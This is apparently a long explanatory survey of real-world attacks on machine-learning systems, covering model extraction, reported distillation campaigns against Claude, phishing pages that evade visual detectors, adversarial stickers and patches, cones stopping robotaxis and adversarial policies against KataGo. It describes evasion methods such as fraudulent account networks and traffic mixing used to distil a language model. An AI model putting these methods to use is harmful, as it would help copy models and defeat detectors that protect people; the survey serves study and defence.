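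Rounding the scores gives up less but also protects less. In the two-feature example, scores rounded to two decimals are 0.27, 0.73 and 0.02. From these the attacker gets an offset of −0.99 and weights of (1.99, −2.90), which are close enough for most purposes. With one decimal, the third score becomes 0.0 and the equation breaks down, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But the attacker can ask about (0, 0.5), where the score rounds to 0.1, and recover a weight of about −2.7.

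Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack on multi-class logistic models. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only verdicts. Rounding was a better defense for some decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions. The attack on trees uses the exact score to identify the branch that an input reached, and rounding can give two branches the same score.

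Limiting queries does little good while exact scores are available, because a limit below 41 queries would make the service useless to most customers. Query limits help more once the scores are hidden. Even for small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 verdicts per model to reach about 99% agreement on test data, and they doubted that copying would then be cheaper than paying for the service. An attacker with many accounts can also get around a limit on each account.

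### Imitating commercial language models

A chatbot's answer is text, and the model behind it may have billions of weights or more, so an attacker can't simply write down $d+1$ equations. The campaigns that AI companies have reported in 2025 and 2026 have a different aim, which is to train an imitator. The imitator's developer sends the commercial model many prompts $x_i$, collects its answers $y_i$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of another model to make those answers as probable as possible:

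$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is a form of distillation, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The imitator can have a different size and design from the original, and the process does not recover the original's weights. The imitator also doesn't match the original on every input, whereas the two-feature copy did after three queries. It learns mainly the skills that the prompts cover, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

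In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Developers can use such grades as the reward when training a model by reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

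Limits on single accounts are a weak defense because the accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily generate. Services that resell access ran the accounts in large networks, replaced those that Anthropic banned and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Many of the prompts looked harmless on their own, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt or shared payment methods.

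The reported numbers grew during the year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic said Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as its own and trained on them. This method is harder to spot because the requests come from real users and lack the repetitive structure that reveals a bulk campaign.

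NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, accuses six companies of distillation and calls it the core of their AI development. It says Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. This fits with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the only misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models is one distillation case. But some of the advisory's dates are wrong. For example, it says DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but that model came out in September.

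China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and used its February findings to argue for export controls on chips. But Just Security mentions that Google also documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, and that in 2024 Microsoft researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. How much the copying helped is much less certain. A count of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them, and DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

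The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the imitator learns less. This has some of the same drawbacks as rounding a score. Wrongly suspected customers get worse answers and may not know it. The agencies' advisory also warns that distillers already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, as Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime did, without querying the model themselves. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that distillation is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

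## The phishing pages that got past a commercial detector

The people who bypassed Cylance and Proofpoint were security researchers with time to study a single product. Criminals rarely publish their methods, so it is harder to learn how they evade ML systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a team that included staff from Meta and the antivirus firm Norton, looked for evidence and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

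An attacker with open-box access can compute a gradient, which shows how much a small change to each part of an input would raise or lower the model's score. Most academic attacks rely on gradients because a program can follow them to a successful input without human judgement. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this also lets an attacker produce such inputs in bulk.

In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. The team found only two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". So they asked a security company for data from its detector.

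### A hundred pages from July 2022

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another well-known firm to steal passwords. The company's detector used several image classifiers for different tasks, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form. Together they produced a score for how likely a page was to be phishing. The system blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent those with intermediate scores to human analysts.

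The researchers looked at the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100, after viewing about 4,600. The pages they discarded had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the training data.

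The most common tactic, used on 25 of the 100 pages, was to change the style of the company's name. Blurred logos appeared on 23 pages and cropping on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company name and 13 left out the logo, including six that left out both. Twelve showed a different logo and 11 a stretched one. The remaining tactics were duplicated forms or grids of images (10), patterned backgrounds (8), disguised login wording such as "Passwrd" (6) and masking (3). The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one tactic.

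Most of these tricks stop software from reading the company's name in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. The researchers traced none of the pages to a gradient computation, but said they couldn't rule one out without asking the attacker.

### Facebook's layers

Phishers could not send a page to the security company's detector and see its score. Facebook's spam defences, which the paper describes from the company's own experience, are even harder to probe. One layer detects bots and scripts, which blocks attacks that query the system repeatedly. Another checks whether an account is fake or stolen, and a third detects behaviour that ordinary users don't show. Only posts that pass all of these layers reach the models that classify content, which researchers usually attack in their papers.

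A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Each post also earns very little, so spam pays only in large volumes, which look abnormal. A spammer who imitates an ordinary user may get through but will hardly earn anything. This reasoning is plausible, but the paper gives no catch rates for the layers. The Facebook case therefore shows why gradient attacks would be awkward there, but not how often anyone tries them.

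### Two contests

In a 2021 contest, organisers from the security industry gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to alter the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability, and a page got past if the probability was below 0.1. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had made. The totals were 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. Testing ten pages on seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winning team made only enough queries for four full rounds.

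Apruzzese and colleagues argue that query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two people from the security firm Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day, using sophisticated changes that drew on their knowledge of web pages. The paper says the winners took eight times as long, though two people over 42 days is seven times one person over 12. Even seven probably overstates the winners' effort, since they made their first submission on day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did.

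The contest is weaker evidence that attackers prefer expertise to algorithms. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's filter, but gave up the idea because it takes many queries. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack, which may have taken little work, and its ranking wouldn't matter to a criminal who could query a detector freely.

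A 2020 malware contest also had a defensive round, in which entrants submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to disguise. The winning detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants sent, but the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program. This trick is related to the one that fooled Cylance.

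### The wrong attacker and the wrong cost

Apruzzese and colleagues compared these cases with 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of those papers, 63% used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% ran experiments on a real ML system, and 27% did not mention costs. The papers that mentioned costs often left out the attacker's working time.

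The paper objects that such research assumes an attacker who faces a single model, knows a lot about it and doesn't mind the expense. A real attacker faces a whole system, usually knows little about it and will choose the cheapest method that works. The authors want researchers to estimate costs for both sides, and to recommend a defence only if the attack is likely and would do more damage than the defence costs.

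Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus firm Sophos, argued in a Twitter exchange that the paper reproduces that optimising an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool whose output varies enough that defenders can't recognise it. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them on a large scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool.

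The argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose an attacker makes $n$ pages, a share $q$ gets through, each success earns $v$, each page costs $c$ to make and the tool costs $F$ to build. The profit is

$$n(qv - c) - F .$$

Suppose a success earns \$50 and a page costs \$1. Blurring logos by hand gets 20% of pages through, for a profit of \$9 a page. A gradient tool costs \$10,000 and gets 80% through, for a profit of \$39 a page before the cost of the tool. The tool becomes more profitable than blurring after about 333 pages, which is a small campaign. But if defenders learn to recognise its output after 200 pages, the attacker has lost \$2,200, while blurring would have made \$1,800. The simple tactic wins in this example only because the tool stops working so soon, and the result would change if building a new one became much cheaper.

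The maker of a detector may give evasion a low priority even when the total damage is large. If ransomware gets past the detector, the customer may pay the ransom while the maker loses little, because contracts often protect the maker.

### How far the hundred pages support the claim

The sample excludes the most successful attacks. Analysts never saw the phishing pages that the detector confidently allowed, so the researchers could not have picked them. An algorithm that stops at the smallest change that flips the detector's answer would leave a page near the decision boundary, where the sample was drawn from, but an attacker could easily keep changing the page until the detector confidently allowed it.

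The researchers may also have missed algorithmic attacks, because they chose pages by looking at screenshots and gradient attacks on images usually make changes that people can't see. Intent is also hard to infer from a picture. A blurred or stretched logo may be a deliberate trick or the result of careless copying. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the pages in a study of how people see them, repeats the warning that the inferred tactics are difficult to verify.

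The evidence also comes from one detector in one month, before the release of ChatGPT. It supports the modest claim that simple tricks work and are common, but it can't rule out gradient attacks.

### Newer measurements of phishing detectors

A much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), supports the modest claim. It tested seven published detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. One of the better detectors, Phishpedia, compares the logo on a page with a list of known logos, then checks whether the web address belongs to the matching brand. With an updated list, it caught 88% of the pages that imitated brands it had been trained on, and 70% of all the pages.

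For each of six detectors, the researchers then examined 1,000 phishing pages it had missed. In Phishpedia's sample, about 74% of the pages differed visibly from what the detector expected. The largest group, 19%, had an outdated logo, which may not be a deliberate tactic. Another 16% had a changed logo background, and 9% had no logo.

In the remaining 26%, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these pages could be from attackers who made subtle changes to stay below the detection threshold. That is possible, but every page that Phishpedia missed scored below its threshold by definition, and a poor copy of a logo could also score that low. The pages also came from reports of known phishing, so this sample too leaves out phishing that nobody caught.

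Their most useful experiment compares simple and algorithmic changes directly. They took genuine pages from 110 brands, gave them misspelt web addresses, altered the logos and measured how many of the resulting fakes two detectors caught:

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Colours changed | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
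| Five algorithmic methods, combined | 58.8% | 21.0% |

Removing the logo worked far better than any of the algorithms. The comparison is a little unfair, since the algorithms made only changes that are hard to see, while a missing logo is obvious. But a phisher doesn't need a change to be invisible as long as victims still type in their passwords. Rotating the logo, another simple change, barely reduced Phishpedia's catch rate.

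Newer detectors catch more phishing pages that have no logo, but they still miss many. In *TraceScope* (2026), earlier visual detectors caught between 0 and 12% of real phishing pages of this kind. The new system, which interacts with the page and also examines its code, caught 56%.

*I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, describes another weakness that is easy to exploit. Visual detectors judge a screenshot, which some of them take about two seconds after a page starts to load. The researchers made logos appear gradually, so that the screenshot caught only part of them. With a quarter of the logo visible, detection by Phishpedia and PhishIntention fell from 100% to 0%. The starting figure is so high because the researchers used pages that PhishIntention had already caught. In a study with 247 people, participants trusted 70% of the altered pages. The study doesn't show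 that criminals have used the trick, but it is another example of how an attacker can defeat the model without any calculation on the model itself.

Some defenders have stopped relying on pictures. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses a small language model that reads a page's code inside the browser. It caught 91% of new phishing pages, more than double the rate of the next best tool they tested. The researchers also tried 16 kinds of evasion and, where one worked, changed the software or retrained the model to resist it. They cite an evaluation in which Google's in-browser detector caught only 14% of real threats. That detector is only one of several protections, but phishers have little reason to spend money on evading it when it catches so few of them.

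### Whether criminals have begun to compute gradients

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model or query it. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the lack of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, also say there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients against a deployed system. They then describe a system where gradients would have helped an attacker. Gmail used a small model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version, so anybody could compute its gradients. By changing 13 bytes of a file, the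 researchers got Magika to misidentify it in 90% of cases, and they showed that malware could get through Gmail's entire pipeline this way. An attacker would otherwise have had to disguise the malware from a specialised scanner, which is much harder.

Google has since deployed a hardened version. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time, so other methods may again be easier than this attack.

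Generative AI could change the costs too. If a language model can write an evasion tool in an afternoon, $F$ falls, and a criminal can afford to replace the tool each time defenders learn to recognise it. But generative AI also makes simple tactics cheaper, for instance by giving every page a slightly different design. None of these studies measures how criminals use it to evade detectors. The nearest result is from Ji and colleagues, who had a neural network redraw the lettering of 41 logos. Phishpedia caught 70.5% of the fakes with redrawn logos, about the same share as with untouched ones.

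The claim still holds for known crime. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it depends on attackers lacking access to the model and on evasion tools being expensive to replace. Gmail was already using a public model, which attackers could access. Attackers who don't compute gradients may still automate their work, as the campaigns to distil Claude show.

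## The Marines who walked past a person detector

Eight US Marines tried to get past a machine that was supposed to detect approaching people, and all of them succeeded. Like the phishers who blurred logos, they guessed at what the detector looked for.

The machine came out of Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game. According to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any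 Marine who touched it undetected would win.

Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The system detected none of the eight. (The press accounts leave out what the other three did.)

### One official's recollection

The story comes from Phil Root, whom DARPA (2018) names as the manager of Squad X. It makes his own programme look bad, which is a reason to believe it, but it is one man's recollection and no published test supports it. Nobody has reported how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it normally, or how often it raised an alarm when nobody was there. If it also missed half the Marines who walked up normally, the box and the tree would explain much less about why it failed.

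Eight attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a system that detected 31% of such approaches would still miss all eight about one time in twenty. They weren't fully independent, since two of the Marines shared a box. But somersaulting for 300 metres takes several minutes, which gave the system many chances to detect the Marines who did it.

DARPA told Business Insider that the story seemed to describe an early prototype, and that in the next experiment the team's detection ability exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. DARPA gave no figures. The date of the game is unclear, but Root was running Squad X in 2018, so the prototype was probably several years old when the book came out. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023.

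### Why the box worked

A typical person detector scores each part of an image for how likely it is to contain a person, and reports one only when a score passes a threshold. The detector in the Marines' test was trained on people walking, so its training did little to determine how it would score a person rolling. An intruder can avoid setting off an alarm by taking an unfamiliar shape that scores low.

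Scharre calls the problem distributional shift, which means a system receives data unlike its training data. Go programs that learn by playing themselves have a similar weakness in positions that rarely come up in those games.

The somersaults and the box probably exposed different weaknesses. A somersaulting Marine is in plain view, and a detector trained on more varied data ought to recognise him. But a camera can't see somebody who is completely inside a box, so even a perfect person detector could correctly report no person. A human guard would still raise the alarm, because the guard's job is to stop anybody getting close, and a box moving across a traffic circle is good evidence that somebody is trying.

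Engineers could add Marines in boxes to the training data, but the next squad could hide under something else. They could also have the system report any moving object it can't identify. That would catch the box, but also stray dogs and blowing rubbish, and soldiers might soon ignore the alarms.

The Marines made large changes to the picture without calculating anything, whereas much of the research on image models studies attackers who calculate small perturbations. Even an $\varepsilon$-robust detector would not have stopped them, because a cardboard box changes the picture by far more than $\varepsilon$. A detector trained on every sort of box could still fail on a small calculated change, so a defender has to test for both kinds of change.

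### Stickers on stop signs

Physical adversarial examples combine the two approaches. A computer calculates the pattern, but the pattern has to be visible to a camera and keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that made a model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They searched for the pattern $\delta$ that minimised

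$$\lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[ J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\right].$$

The mask $M$ confines the pattern to a few areas of the sign, which the researchers shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art. The first term keeps the pattern small, and NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. $J$ is low when the model $f$ gives the attacker's chosen answer $y^*$. The researchers averaged $J$ over many images $x_i$ of the sign under different conditions, with $T_i$ shifting and turning the pattern to match the sign in each image, so a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly.

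Black and white stickers in an abstract design made the model give the wrong speed limit in all 15 stationary test positions, from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames tested from video shot in a car moving at up to 20 mph. Stickers laid out as graffiti worked in only two thirds of the stationary positions. Against a second model, the abstract design worked in 80% of stationary positions and 87.5% of video frames.

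The researchers had several advantages over a vandal with stickers. They had built both models and knew the weights. The models were classifiers, which only name the sign in a picture. The researchers also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%.

A car must first use a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. The title of *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states an early objection. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

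### A patch that hides a person

People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs, because they differ in clothes, size and posture while stop signs all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid people from YOLOv2 with a printed patch, about 40 cm square, held in front of the body. YOLOv2 is a popular detector that gives each candidate box in a picture an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain an object. A program pasted the patch onto photographs of many different people, randomly varied its angle, size and brightness, and adjusted its pixels to lower the highest objectness score.

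On test photographs, the best patch cut the share of people detected from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% because the researchers used the detector's own findings on the untouched photographs as the right answers. A patch of random noise cut the share to 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the drop. A patch designed to lower the score for "person" instead of objectness left 77.58% detected. When the researchers lowered both scores together, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

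All these percentages are for patches that the program pasted in digitally. The researchers tested a printed patch only by filming people holding it, and reported that it generally worked quite well if people held it in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reviews later work that put such patches on T-shirts and added others for the face, arms and legs.

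An intruder using the patch would need to know roughly which detector was in use. Hiding in a cardboard box requires no such knowledge and would probably work against most detectors that look for a human shape. But anybody nearby would notice a box crossing the road, and a person in a strangely patterned T-shirt would attract less attention.

### The same attacks on cars in showrooms

Researchers had occasionally tried adversarial signs on a commercial car, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success on one car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands in the US. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with three published methods, including the one from Eykholt and colleagues.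 They could not see inside the cars' software, so they designed each pattern to fool one of two public detectors and relied on it to fool the cars as well.

Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, giving five functions to attack. Attacking each function with three methods and two public detectors gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the sign three times for each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original researchers' transfer tests.

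Published success rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low rate is a memory for signs. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the missing sign. A car like this needs to detect a sign only once on its approach, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If each of $k$ moments is independent and the attack works with probability $p$, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

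$$p^k .$$

With $p = 0.9$ and ten moments, that is about 35%, and with $p = 0.5$ it is about 0.1%. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames, so an attack that fools 84.8% of them would usually succeed.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. If a fake has an independent chance $p$ of working at each of $k$ moments, the chance that it works at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a fake that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding over ten moments. In simulations with one of the published methods, fake signs succeeded 64.2% of the time, while attempts to hide a sign succeeded 12.4% of the time. The researchers did not test fake signs on the actual cars.

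But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Perhaps most of the patterns didn't transfer, as with the patch from Thys and colleagues.

Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three runs, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sun. A faster car would have less time to detect a sign, which might help an attacker, though motion blur could spoil the pattern.

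Testing one car took a little over two hours, so an attacker could rent the same model of car and find out which patterns work. But a vandal at a junction can't choose which cars drive past, and a driver who misses the warning on the dashboard may still see the sign. There are also easier ways to cause trouble, such as knocking the sign over, an example given by Gilmer and colleagues.

### Cones on the bonnet

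In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled driverless taxis with traffic cones. The anonymous group Safe Street Rebel objected to Cruise and Waymo using the city as a testing ground. Its members ran up to an empty taxi, put a cone on the bonnet and left. The car flashed its lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reported dozens of incidents over a few months.

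Neither company would explain why this worked. *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* (Cuthbertson) attributes it to a safety feature that treats the cone as a construction hazard the car can't pass. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) also mentions that a cone can block the cameras. If Cuthbertson is right, the car may have recognised the cone correctly. The protesters were attacking the availability of the service, so they succeeded as long as the car stopped, regardless of how its software classified the cone.

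Some simple arithmetic shows why a cautious car is easy to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that the road ahead is dangerous, $H$ the cost of driving on if it is, and $S$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

$$pH > S, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{S}{H} .$$

If an accident is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in 10,000, so a protester only has to create that much doubt. The companies have not published their actual rules, but Ziwen Wan, a researcher who studied open-source driving software, told NPR that designers make self-driving cars very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. A human driver would be cautious too, but could get out and remove the cone.

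Three years later, cones still stop Waymo's cars. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that police suspect one man of about 30 attacks since the company began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. He reportedly blocks a taxi with his own car, sets out cones to trap it and throws eggs. Because his car also blocks the taxi, the case is weaker evidence about cones than the San Francisco protests were. The district attorney's office declined to press charges. Waymo's response, as Tangermann relays it, concerned law enforcement and mentioned no software changes.

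People can exploit the car's caution around pedestrians in the same way. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* describes a man who punched a Waymo's windows and threatened the three people inside for six minutes one night in January 2026. The car was programmed to stop when a person was very close, so it drove away only after a crowd distracted him.

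According to Gazetteer SF, Waymo withdrew its cars from parts of San Francisco during protests against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. That protects the cars but leaves those streets without its robotaxi service, which is also what Safe Street Rebel wanted.

Relaxing the rule about cones would risk the opposite failure. In June 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars had driven into highway construction zones 13 times, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The company had already taken all its taxis off highways in May.

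## The amateur who beat superhuman Go programs

The person detector learned from six days of Marines walking around, so it is not very surprising that somersaults defeated it. By June 2022 KataGo, the strongest Go program anybody can download, had trained on about 2.9 billion samples from games against itself and was much stronger than any human. But early in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat a bot based on KataGo in 14 games out of 15.

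Pelrine had learned how to do this by studying the games of another program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes how Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Pelrine, trained that program solely to beat KataGo.

### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group, which comes off the board.

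A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. To survive, a surrounded group without two eyes has to make them, capture some of the stones around it, or connect to a safe group. If it can do none of these, players call it dead and often leave it on the board because the outcome is already clear.

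The game ends when both players pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few extra points for moving second. A much stronger player may give the opponent handicap stones, which are free moves at the start.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns two main outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning. Playing from the policy alone, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

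KataGo normally adds a tree search, which explores possible continuations and adds one position to the tree at a time. Each addition is a visit, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. To decide where to look next, the search starts at the current position and steps to the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)} .$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already searched after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $S$ is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, and $S(c)$ is the number from $c$ onwards. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies worst for KataGo. When the visits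 run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has searched most.

KataGo learns by playing games against itself. Training then adjusts the policy to match the moves the search chose and the value to match who won. A better network improves the search, which produces better training data. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits and much stronger than the best human players at 4,096.

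### An opponent trained against one program

The researchers gave their attacker gray-box access to KataGo's network. They trained the attacker much as KataGo trains, with two changes. First, the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary search assumes the opponent plays as the program itself would.

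The attacker began as a random network, which would have lost every game to a strong KataGo and learned little. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, so the researchers first trained the attacker against a weak version and switched to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose. Later they let KataGo search more.

Their first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the automatic scoring rules. Human players would probably have awarded these games to KataGo, since they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the automatic rules, and that they had switched off its settings for human-style play. The attack stopped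 working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. A new attacker trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring

An expert on the team analysed a game that the new attacker won as White against KataGo, which had 1,600 visits a move. White played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 White began a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group that a good player would regard as dead. White's other stones stayed mostly near the edges, so KataGo came to dominate the centre.

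From move 74, White slowly surrounded the black stones that enclosed the little square. Over more than a hundred moves, those stones joined into a ring, with white stones inside and outside it. Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. The simplest defence against this kind of attack is to capture the small group inside the ring. KataGo didn't defend, so it lost the ring and therefore the game.

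In most such games, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the patch hadn't caused the weakness. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

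Search helps because it can look ahead to the capture, where the network no longer misjudges the position. The researchers took ten positions from lost games, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight with 500,000. However, those games came from an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained only against weak search.

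The final attacker set longer traps. In games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. If each side has three plausible moves at every turn, two extra moves mean nine times as many sequences to check. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

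### Better than KataGo and worse than a beginner

The attacker is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it in both their games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

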